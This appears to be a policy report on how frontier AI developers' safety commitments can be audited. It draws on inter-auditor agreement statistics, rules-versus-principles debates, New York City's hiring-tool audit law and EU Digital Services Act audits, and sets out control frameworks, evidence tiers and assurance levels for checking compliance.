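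The percentage of matching verdicts makes a vague requirement look better than it is. Two auditors who usually answer "compliant" will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the auditors would agree if each kept the same share of "compliant" verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

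In an invented case, two auditors judge the same 100 commitments:

| | Auditor B: compliant | Auditor B: non-compliant |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A: compliant** | 60 | 15 |
| **Auditor A: non-compliant** | 15 | 10 |

The two auditors agreed on 70 of the 100 commitments, so observed agreement is 0.70. Each auditor found 75 commitments compliant and 25 non-compliant. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have answered "compliant" in 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of cases and "non-compliant" in 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which makes chance agreement 0.625. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20, which means the auditors achieved only a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

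Auditor A found 25 breaches, and auditor B would have cleared the developer of 15 of them. With a requirement this vague, the choice of auditor affects the result more than it should.

Kappa is hard to interpret when breaches are rare. Suppose both auditors find 90 commitments compliant, and each finds five breaches that the other does not. They agree 90% of the time, but kappa is about −0.05. The low value is justified, since they never agreed on a breach. But if they had agreed on just two of the ten breaches and each had found four of the others alone, kappa would have been 0.29. Anyone who runs such a test should publish the full table of both auditors' findings and include plenty of doubtful cases in the sample. No single value of kappa makes a requirement auditable. A heavy fine requires closer agreement than an internal recommendation does.

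A low kappa can result from unclear wording, but also from an auditor misreading a log. Auditors therefore need to record their reasons, so that someone can separate disagreements about the text from disagreements about the facts. If new auditors agree much more often when given a definition of the disputed word, the wording was probably the cause.

High agreement between auditors can also mislead. Any two auditors would agree on whether a developer had published a document with "safety" in its title. Agreement measures whether a criterion is reliable, not whether it is relevant or complete, so a legislator could get high agreement by setting only trivial requirements.

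### Detailed rules or broad principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses how specific the requirements for frontier AI should be. A rule fixes the required conduct in advance, like a speed limit of 70 miles per hour. A principle sets an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves drivers to work out what that means. Rules and principles are the two ends of a scale, and requirements in the same law can fall at different points on it.

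If verification were the only concern, rules would be the better choice. Companies know beforehand what they are allowed to do, and auditors can compare conduct directly with the text. Enforcement usually costs less because fewer cases need individual judgement, and regulators have less room to be arbitrary.

But compliance with a rule can be easy to verify even when the danger remains. Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted far more on the road. Rules for AI can also go out of date within months. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, point out that an audit standard suited to ChatGPT at its release would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. By then OpenAI had replaced the underlying model and added image input and generation. In early 2023, outsiders built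 AutoGPT, a program that used several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit of the model had tested for this use.

Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules as good practices emerge. They argue that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also think it is easier for a regulator to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to prescribe them. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, took a similar view of SB 53 and praised its drafters for their restraint. He had criticized California's more demanding 2024 bill.

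One reply to this defence of SB 53 is that the argument for principles depends on close oversight, which California left out. Schuett and colleagues want regulators and independent third parties to monitor closely how developers apply the principles. The regulators would need powers to investigate and to correct inadequate practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. SB 53 has the open wording without that oversight, so a developer seldom has to defend its interpretation to anyone. A defender of flexible duties can still support stronger oversight. Ball, for example, is one of the many contributors to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for outside auditors with deep access to companies' private information, although contributors did not have to endorse every claim in it.

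Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their recommendation and accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if some of them fail. One assumption, that regulators have limited expertise, looks weaker now than in 2024, given how quickly the UK AI Security Institute got past OpenAI's safeguards. But testing safeguards is a way of assessing a company's work, so the example also supports their view that governments are better at assessing practices than at prescribing them. Another assumption is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They admit that the implication of this is unclear; a company that would interpret a principle too loosely might also exploit loopholes in a rule.

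The history of nuclear power doesn't settle the matter either. American regulators began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, the opposite of the order Schuett and colleagues propose for AI. But the early nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than the industry did, because the US military had developed it, and AI regulators don't have that advantage.

A requirement can also be exact about procedure and leave substance open, which avoids much of the conflict. A law could require a developer to write down, before testing, which result would stop a release and who would decide, without setting that result itself. An auditor could check compliance from dated records, and an adequacy review could then examine whether the chosen result was strict enough. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025)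 gives a reason to make rules on such matters the most exact. Decision rights and oversight arrangements change infrequently, so audit findings about them stay valid for longer than findings about a model's behaviour, which lose their value quickly as people discover new jailbreaks and developers change their models.

### Who should write the missing detail

Someone still has to supply the numbers and measurement methods. Schuett and colleagues would choose who does this by considering who has the expertise and information, who can easily update the text, whose incentives match the public interest, and whether anyone above them can oversee the work. No candidate does well on all four criteria.

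Legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, and they can set simple quantities, as California did with its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. But laws usually take longer to change than other rules, and few legislators could judge a protocol for testing whether a model helps with pathogens. They can leave such technical details to a regulator with rulemaking power, as New York did with DIGIT.

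Developers know enough to write definitions and can revise one in an afternoon, but they benefit from lenient ones. The IAASB treats specially written criteria as unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report, and considers it desirable for the intended readers or the client to acknowledge that the criteria suit the readers' purposes. When the developer is the client, its acknowledgement provides little assurance. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's choices. The date of a definition also affects its credibility. OpenAI's narrower reading of its misalignment clause would have been more convincing if the company had published it before anyone tested GPT-5.3-Codex.

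Standards bodies bring companies, experts and other interested groups together to agree on technical specifications. In the European Union, if a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the law. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been slow to produce such standards for the AI Act. The Commission's original request set a deadline of April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only that October. The request covered high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, but not general-purpose models. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard covers their duties.

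Keeping up is a serious problem for any consensus process in this field, because major models appear roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. Schuett and colleagues add that industry may dominate a standards body and neglect harm to outsiders. Even a finished standard may need further work before auditors can use it. ICAEW notes that ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used information security standard, is not a suitable criterion for assurance until someone converts it into specific control objectives for the company concerned.

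Manheim and colleagues would instead create an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent body that develops audit methods and keeps revising them. They call the current production of audit standards harmful because it yields many inconsistent documents that soon go out of date. This seems too strong for requirements about dates, records and responsibilities, which go out of date slowly, and the board would have to issue standards of its own. The case for a permanent board is stronger for test methods. Industry could still capture it, and Manheim and colleagues cite examples of capture in pharmaceutical regulation. Brundage and colleagues propose a related body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Either body could reasonably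 decide how to measure resistance to jailbreaks, but audit specialists have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a political question.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better methods and could lose their licences if they missed the government's targets. Competition could produce detailed rules faster than a legislature or a standards committee would, but developers might also choose the most lenient regulator, so the threat of losing a licence has to be credible. That is difficult for catastrophic risks. A government can compare two road-safety regulators by counting deaths, but a lax regulator of frontier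 AI might go for years without a catastrophe, just as a strict one might. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators by indirect measures, such as how well safeguards withstand attack, and would need criteria precise enough for its own inspectors to agree on the results.

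## What happened when loosely worded laws required audits

Two laws outside frontier AI already require audits under open-ended rules, and the results are public. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. It gave auditors an exact formula but let employers decide whether they had to use it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires annual audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first reports in late 2024. The EU named the companies covered, but some of their duties were so broad that auditors struggled to judge compliance.

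### The formula in New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before they use it, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules.

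The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and then an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%). The impact ratio for women is 0.470 / 0.480, or about 0.98. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

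Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but employers still pay attention to 0.8 because, under a federal rule of thumb, a lower ratio suggests possible discrimination.

Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratios, but they may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they justify this and publish the group's size and selection rate. Of the 14 combined groups in DCWP's example, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.79. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio. A statistical reason to allow this is that one selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. The tool selected seven of these women, and an eighth would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

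### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does so when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence.

Two employers can rent the same program for scoring CVs and have different duties under the law. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a written test 30% each, needs an audit. An employer that gives each of the three a third of the weight, and never lets the score overrule anything else, does not need one, so the law does not protect its applicants.

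Each employer makes this judgement about its own hiring process. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for evidence of compliance from 391 employers, many of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and job listings as an applicant might.

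The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They found 14 reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City. They may have missed some notices, because the students did not apply for jobs and employers may send notices by email.

When a report was missing, outsiders could not tell whether the employer had broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer might use no hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. Taken alone, the researchers' count is consistent with a compliance rate of anywhere from about 5% to nearly 100%.

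The researchers also sent the employers a survey. Of the 26 that completed it, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. This suggests that the law changed at least one company's conduct, though a count of audit reports would not show it.

The published results also looked suspiciously good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with poor results had a reason not to publish them, since a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. People in the audit industry told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, in interviews for the companion study *Auditing Work* (2024), that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These accounts do not show how common this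 was, but they make the published ratios a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

### Two reviews of the same companies

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law up to June of that year. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential instances.

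This comes close to the test of giving two auditors the same file, although counts of problems do not show how often the reviewers agreed about each company. The Comptroller blamed the difference on DCWP's procedures, because DCWP staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so vague wording was probably not the main cause.

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, and this worked badly too. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% were misrouted and never reached the department. Applicants were already unlikely to complain, since they often could not know whether an employer had used a tool the law covered.

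DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. That could help with null compliance, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use a score can question the employer's claim that the score has little effect on hiring decisions.

### Platforms supplied their own benchmarks

The DSA avoids much of the uncertainty about who is covered because the European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must commission and pay for an independent audit every year. Zornetta (2026) points out in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that these auditors had no equivalent of the standards that financial auditors have developed over decades.

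Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA were especially hard to audit. They require platforms to assess systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, civic discourse and public health, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. (The AI Act uses "systemic risk" for a different set of dangers.) The DSA does not specify how much risk may remain after these measures.

EU rules require auditors to state the criteria they used for each duty, and allow them to draw on the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to explain what they thought the law required. He found that the accounting firm EY, in its audit of Facebook, mostly used the law's own wording as its criteria, sometimes adding a definition from Facebook's management. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded legal interpretation,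 and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The 2025 audit reports on X and the fashion retailer Zalando also made each company responsible for interpretations and benchmarks.

Some of these benchmarks were precise. Facebook took "timely" handling of users' complaints to mean within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as seven infringements in a year, after which it blocked the user regionally for 24 hours. An auditor can easily check whether Facebook followed these definitions, but is also supposed to assess compliance with the law, including whether seven is a fair reading of "frequently". Holznagel thought the threshold surprisingly lenient and found no instance of EY challenging Meta's interpretation of the law.

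Auditors mostly checked procedure when they assessed systemic risk. Albert (2025) read all 19 first-round reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors looked for a documented risk assessment, measures linked to each risk, and paperwork in the required form. The DSA also requires a new assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. Auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None said that a particular feature should have had an assessment, which would have required deciding what "critical" meant.

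Holznagel argues that auditors should interpret the law themselves. They would sometimes disagree, as lower courts do, but he considers this useful because competing readings can lead to a consensus. The public would learn more from an auditor's interpretation than from a copied clause. But higher courts settle disagreements between lower courts, and auditors would need a similar authority, such as the Commission, to settle theirs. Otherwise, a platform's obligations would depend on which auditor it hired.

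### Different verdicts and missing verdicts

Under the DSA, an auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, and most of the verdicts on Articles 34 and 35 were positive, with or without comments. Only X received negative ones. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it.

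X may have complied less than other platforms, so the verdicts alone do not prove that FTI was stricter. The firms' treatment of duties under investigation is better evidence that they followed different rules. Auditors issued disclaimers, which means they declined to give an opinion, on Articles 34 and 35 for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was investigating them. For Facebook, EY withheld its conclusion on 14 provisions in all, reasoning that the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen. FTI reached conclusions about X even though the Commission was investigating it on the same duties.

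An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended withholding opinions in many such cases. Holznagel finds no basis for this in Article 37, and the firms' reasoning is weak. EY acknowledged that Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor can report what it found in a company's records and warn that a regulator may have more evidence. If it withholds its opinion, readers get no independent assessment of the duties that most worry the regulator.

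X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, another member of the industry group. X may have switched auditors for reasons unrelated to FTI's audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating, so the public had no independent judgement on whether X had fixed the problems.

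Auditors can reach the same verdict without agreeing on what a duty requires. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors had checked eight platforms on one narrow duty, to let users declare that their posts contain advertising. All eight passed, but the auditors seemed to interpret the duty differently, and some tested compliance more rigorously than others.

### The later rounds

The second round, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that positive verdicts on individual obligations had risen from 72% to 79%, while negative ones had fallen from 11% to 6%. KPMG is itself a DSA auditor. Its percentages exclude obligations on which auditors withheld a verdict, so the average could improve if an auditor declined to judge a duty that a platform had previously failed. The two rounds also covered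 different sets of platforms. The figures are therefore weak evidence that platforms changed their conduct.

The results for particular duties are more informative:

| Duty in the second round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the documents behind risk assessments (Article 34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Tell people promptly what was decided about content they reported, and how to challenge it (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
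| Mitigate systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors usually reached a clear yes or no on the two concrete duties, although platforms did well on one and badly on the other. On the duty to mitigate systemic risk, auditors most often gave a verdict of "positive with comments". KPMG attributes the many such verdicts on Articles 34 and 35 to the broad and subjective interpretation of those articles. The low share of negative verdicts on Article 35(1) is therefore not good evidence that platforms controlled systemic risks better than they handled notifications.

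Auditors combined their findings inconsistently. X's auditor gave no negative verdict on any single obligation but gave a negative verdict overall because of the many open investigations. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion. Google's (2025) report on its app store added a category, "Partial compliance", labelled "negative – except for". A reader who compares only the overall verdicts could easily misunderstand how the companies differ.

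The third round covers 2025–26, and its reports do not appear to be public yet. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, expected its scope to widen to include a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data, and expected guidelines on protecting children to influence the audits. The DSA requires "appropriate and proportionate" protection, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 specify that asking users to state their age is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, but auditors can use them to challenge a platform's own definition of those terms. Auditors of systemic risk need similar guidance, and Albert expects their audits to add very little until the Commission clarifies what it wants from them.

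### What transfers to frontier AI

Regulators of frontier AI should find it easier than New York City did to identify the companies they oversee. The companies are few, and an auditor with access to the records could check whether a model exceeds California's computing threshold. New York State's filing requirement will also produce a list of large developers from 2027, although a company that wrongly considers itself exempt would not appear on it.

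Null compliance can still occur with individual events. If California receives no incident report from a developer, there may have been no incident, or the developer may have decided the incident didn't meet the legal definition. The break-in at Hugging Face became public anyway, but a less visible event might not. An exact reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer alone decides whether the duty applies. A regulator could require developers to record each serious event they chose not to report and why, so that an auditor could review those decisions.

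Wright and colleagues propose that the hiring law cover tools based on their purpose, regardless of how employers claim to use them. A comparable rule for AI developers could apply at a measured level of capability or access instead of at "extensive" internal use.

The DSA audits are most relevant to the compliance audits in Illinois and to the EU Code of Practice, which leaves "acceptable" risk open-ended. An auditor asked whether a developer has kept catastrophic risk acceptably low would probably check, as platform auditors did, that an assessment exists and follows the developer's method. A signed report based on those checks would not show that the risk was low.

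Holznagel's complaint about companies' own benchmarks applies less strongly to California's SB 53, which holds developers to their own frameworks. Under that law, a developer's own threshold is a legitimate criterion. The danger is that the developer also interprets its framework after a dispute begins, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The DSA is a useful precedent because its audits made Facebook's definitions of "timely" and "frequently" public. A similar requirement could make AI developers publish what they mean by "extensive" use before they release a model, when outsiders can still object.

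Poor audits could do more harm in frontier AI than in social media or hiring because outsiders have fewer other ways to check. Anyone can open a Facebook account and see how the platform handles a complaint, and a hiring tool makes enough decisions for an auditor to calculate rates. The evidence about a model in internal use is mostly inside the company, and catastrophes are too rare to calculate rates from. The European Commission can investigate a platform whatever its auditor concludes, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. California has no power of inspection to make up for a weak audit.

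## How auditors turn an open commitment into checks

An auditor can turn a broad commitment into separate points that a reviewer can observe and score, which Homewood and colleagues call "operationalisation". Some platform auditors under the DSA instead copied vague commitments into their reports. Homewood and colleagues mention a commitment to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report". A capability report describes what a developer's tests revealed about a new model's dangerous abilities, and managers use it to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. Outside experts might point out that a test was too easy, or that a result is more worrying than the company thinks. The purpose of asking them is clear, but a reviewer has to make several decisions before checking whether the company did so.

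### Listing the commitments and their possible readings

The reviewer first lists every commitment that someone could check separately. Seeking internal feedback and seeking external feedback are separate entries, because a company could do one and not the other. Procedural commitments are usually the easiest to list. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, all the early versions of Anthropic's policy included some, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer.

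Other passages only look like commitments. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table with one column for the company's own plans and another for what the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry column unilaterally, and explains in a footnote that the column of plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere. It also describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals on which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments". A reviewer who ignored these distinctions would accuse Anthropic of breaking promises it never made. The reviewer should still record which passages were left off the list of commitments, so that readers can see how much of a framework is binding.

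Auditors next write down every plausible reading of each commitment. "External" could cover anyone who is not an employee, including an investor, or only experts with no financial interest in the company. To "solicit" feedback could mean asking for it or receiving it. The experts might get the whole report or a summary, and they might get it before or after the company decides to release the model. Two options on each of four points make 16 combinations. Under the loosest, a company could comply by emailing a summary to an investor a month after release, even if the investor never replied. The strictest would require independent experts to read the full report and reply before the company made its decision.

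The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why auditors need to check timing. When the model was released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute had tested it before deployment and "will also receive a minimally redacted copy of the capabilities report". Testing a model is different from commenting on the company's report about it, and the future tense leaves open whether the copies arrived before the launch. This isn't evidence of a breach, because feedback after release would satisfy some readings of the commitment. An auditor would have to ask both organizations when they received the report and whether Anthropic invited comments.

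### Fixing one reading before seeing the results

The reviewer should choose a reading of the commitment before finding out whether the company meets it. Likewise, OpenAI's narrow reading of its misalignment clause would have been more convincing if the company had stated it before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The reviewer can base this choice on the ordinary meaning of the words, the purpose of the commitment, the rest of the framework and the company's earlier practice. The company should have a chance to object, and the reviewer should keep dated records of the choice and any objection.

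Suppose the reviewer decides that the company must send the report, with only security-sensitive passages removed, to at least one expert with no financial interest in the company and invite comments before the release decision. Asking for comments before the decision fits the report's purpose better because managers use the report to make that decision, although the company might fairly object that later feedback would still improve its next report.

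The chosen reading does not require the expert to reply, because "solicit" ordinarily means "ask for". A promise to obtain comments would be better, but a compliance reviewer who enforced it would be holding the company to a commitment it had not made. The weakness of the promise should be assessed in an adequacy review. If two readings remain equally plausible, the reviewer can run the checks under both and report both verdicts.

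The reviewer then states what must be true if the company has kept the commitment. Here it could be that "before each release decision, an independent expert has had the report for at least ten working days and an invitation to criticise it". The reviewer added the ten-day minimum to give the expert a realistic chance to respond, and the audit report should acknowledge that addition.

### Grades, controls and maturity levels

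Homewood and colleagues compare three ways to assess a commitment. The one that takes the least work is to grade the framework's text as it stands, with a pass or fail, a degree of compliance or a degree of confidence. Readers can easily match the grades to the framework, and nobody has to write further documents. But the grade doesn't show how the reviewer interpreted the text, so agreement between two reviewers, measured by kappa, may be low, and the company learns little about what to fix.

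In a control framework, the company or a firm it hires lists the required outcomes, then identifies existing controls or designs new ones to achieve them. In one of Homewood and colleagues' examples, the required outcome is that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) remains accurate after release. The controls include assigning two named employees to monitor it and reviewing threats every quarter. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each outcome and notes any deviations. Financial auditors have long worked this way, so companies can draw on existing standards. Staff also find a specific control easier to follow than a vague promise. The disadvantages are the cost of designing the controls, the need to change them for later reviews, and the risk that rigid controls will slow a company's response to a new danger.

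A company could also choose controls that it can easily satisfy. For example, it might name two monitors who never open the safety case. The reviewer therefore has to check both whether the controls are in place and whether following them would bring about the intended outcome.

In the third method, auditors grade the process behind a commitment on a maturity scale. A common version has five levels, from "reactive", where staff act informally and inconsistently, to "optimized", where outsiders have verified that the process is among the best. Companies often aim for the third level, where they have fully defined the process, carry it out consistently and measure how well it works. If the commitment is to seek external feedback, a company at the first level might occasionally ask a friendly academic for comments. At the second level it would have a written procedure, and at the third it would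 follow that procedure for every model and consider the comments in its decisions. A company at the fourth level might also track which criticisms proved right and use the results to choose better experts.

A maturity scale can help a company improve, but it takes a lot of work to create and doesn't clearly show whether the company complied. A company with a mature process might have skipped it once under pressure, while a less organised rival might have kept its promise every time. Homewood and colleagues think such scales probably go beyond a compliance review, since the company has to define several levels when only one marks compliance. They suggest that a company wanting more than simple grades start with a light control framework and add detail later. That seems best for the feedback promise too, because a handful of controls covers it.

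### Five controls for one promise

The table shows one possible set of controls for external feedback, with different evidence for whether each control exists and whether it operated.

| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it operated at a launch |
|---|---|---|
| A named manager selects outside experts and checks them for financial ties | Written selection rules | The experts' signed declarations, compared with the company's payment records |
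| The experts receive the report and an invitation to comment at least ten working days before the release decision | Written procedure with the deadline | Dated transfer log, confirmed by the experts |
| Only the security team may remove passages, and it gives a reason for each cut | Redaction rules | The full report, compared with the version the experts received |
| Whoever decides on the release receives all comments unedited | A decision form with a place for them | Copies of the comments from the experts, compared with the decision file |
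| The release software blocks a launch until someone files the comments or a note that none arrived | Software settings | Launch logs, including any overrides |

The first three controls follow from the chosen reading of the promise. The last two go beyond that reading to help ensure that managers see the feedback and nobody forgets to ask for it. If a manager edited the comments, the company's process would have a serious weakness, but the company would still have solicited feedback. The reviewer should therefore decide in advance which failed controls would count as a breach.

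Gomez and colleagues describe how auditors assess both how a control is designed and how it works in practice. Suppose a developer had all five controls throughout the year and launched models in January, April, July and October. The experts received the report on time for three launches. In July, the developer brought the launch forward to beat a competitor, a manager overrode the software block, and the report went out two days after the release decision. A reviewer who visited in December and asked only whether the controls existed would find nothing wrong.

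Sampling could also miss the failure. A reviewer who picked two of the four launches at random would have a 50% chance of missing July, and one who tested two of the five controls at random would have a 60% chance of missing a single faulty one. Auditors sample payments because companies make thousands of them, but a frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, so a reviewer can check them all. An average would also mislead, because the control worked 75% of the time but failed when the company was in the greatest hurry, which is when outside criticism might have mattered most.

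### What each tier of evidence can establish

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for a compliance review into four tiers. One tier, structural evidence, covers how a company intends to govern itself and includes organisation charts, board minutes, public statements and managers' signed assurances. A system card that mentions outside experts is also structural evidence. Companies can share such documents easily and with little risk, but a reviewer who sees nothing else can't tell whether they are accurate. Homewood and colleagues warn that a control framework may be inappropriate for a review based only on this tier, because testing controls usually requires more detailed evidence.

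Procedural evidence, such as internal instructions, system documentation and approval emails, describes how a process should work and sometimes records that a step took place, and it can support useful conclusions by itself. Gomez and colleagues cite a review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, of how OpenAI had tested whether outsiders could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to make it dangerous. Working from documentation, METR could recommend improvements to the method without having the model's weights or running its own tests. However, such a review cannot confirm that the company followed the method. Staff who expect an auditor to read their messages may also move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

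To find out what employees actually do, reviewers collect operational evidence by interviewing staff, sitting in on meetings, following a task from beginning to end and questioning people outside the company. Gomez and colleagues point to Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures. For the feedback promise, some of the best operational evidence is also easy to get, because the reviewer can ask the outside experts what they received and when. Employees' accounts are useful too, although some employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation or would profit from a successful launch.

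Technical evidence comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes raw test results, logs and the reviewer's own tests. A reviewer could use it to check that the capability report described the results correctly and that the company released the model version it had tested. Gomez and colleagues suggest verifying the version cryptographically, which in practice means comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights. This tier requires scarce expertise and exposes a company's most sensitive material, though companies can restrict what reviewers see. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, time-limited and rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini.

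More access generally allows more confident findings, but the most sensitive evidence is not always the most relevant. For example, a reviewer checking whether an expert received a report about a model would learn more from a short call to the expert than from weeks of testing the model.

### When the verdict is "cannot be determined"

After the tests, the reviewer gives a verdict on each commitment. Homewood and colleagues accept that a reviewer may have to report that they cannot determine compliance with a requirement. The reviewer should explain whether the cause is unclear wording or missing evidence, because the first calls for revising the framework and the second for better records.

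Suppose in the July example the company had deleted its transfer logs after 90 days and the experts no longer remembered when the report arrived. The reviewer could not tell whether the company had kept its promise for that launch. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem in a sample audit finding, in which routine deletion removed key data about an incident before anyone investigated it. If the company had also promised to keep the logs, deleting them would have broken that separate promise. The reviewer should publish the number of undetermined commitments alongside the passes and failures, because otherwise a company's pass rate could improve because it had lost the evidence of its failures.

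Some commitments are so weak that no conduct could breach them. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. A company that never consulted anyone would comply with that sentence. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with conditional promises that specify when the company will consult experts. They also suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer definitions, so the next review can start from a clearer text.

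### How much confidence an audit deserves

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show differences in reviewers' time and access. Two reviewers could use the same controls and reach the same verdict even if one spent three weeks reading what the company provided and the other spent a year inside the company.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor can detect |
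|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Obvious dangerous capabilities and glaring gaps between policies and documentation |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
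| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

At AAL-1, an auditor checking the feedback promise might have to accept a manager's signed statement that the experts received the report. At AAL-2, the auditor could read the decision records and interview the people involved, but might not learn about a model the company used only internally. An AAL-3 auditor would follow the release decision as it happened. At AAL-4, the auditors would also consider whether someone had forged the logs. Brundage and colleagues think audits at the two lower levels can reveal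 mistakes but are less likely to reveal fraud.

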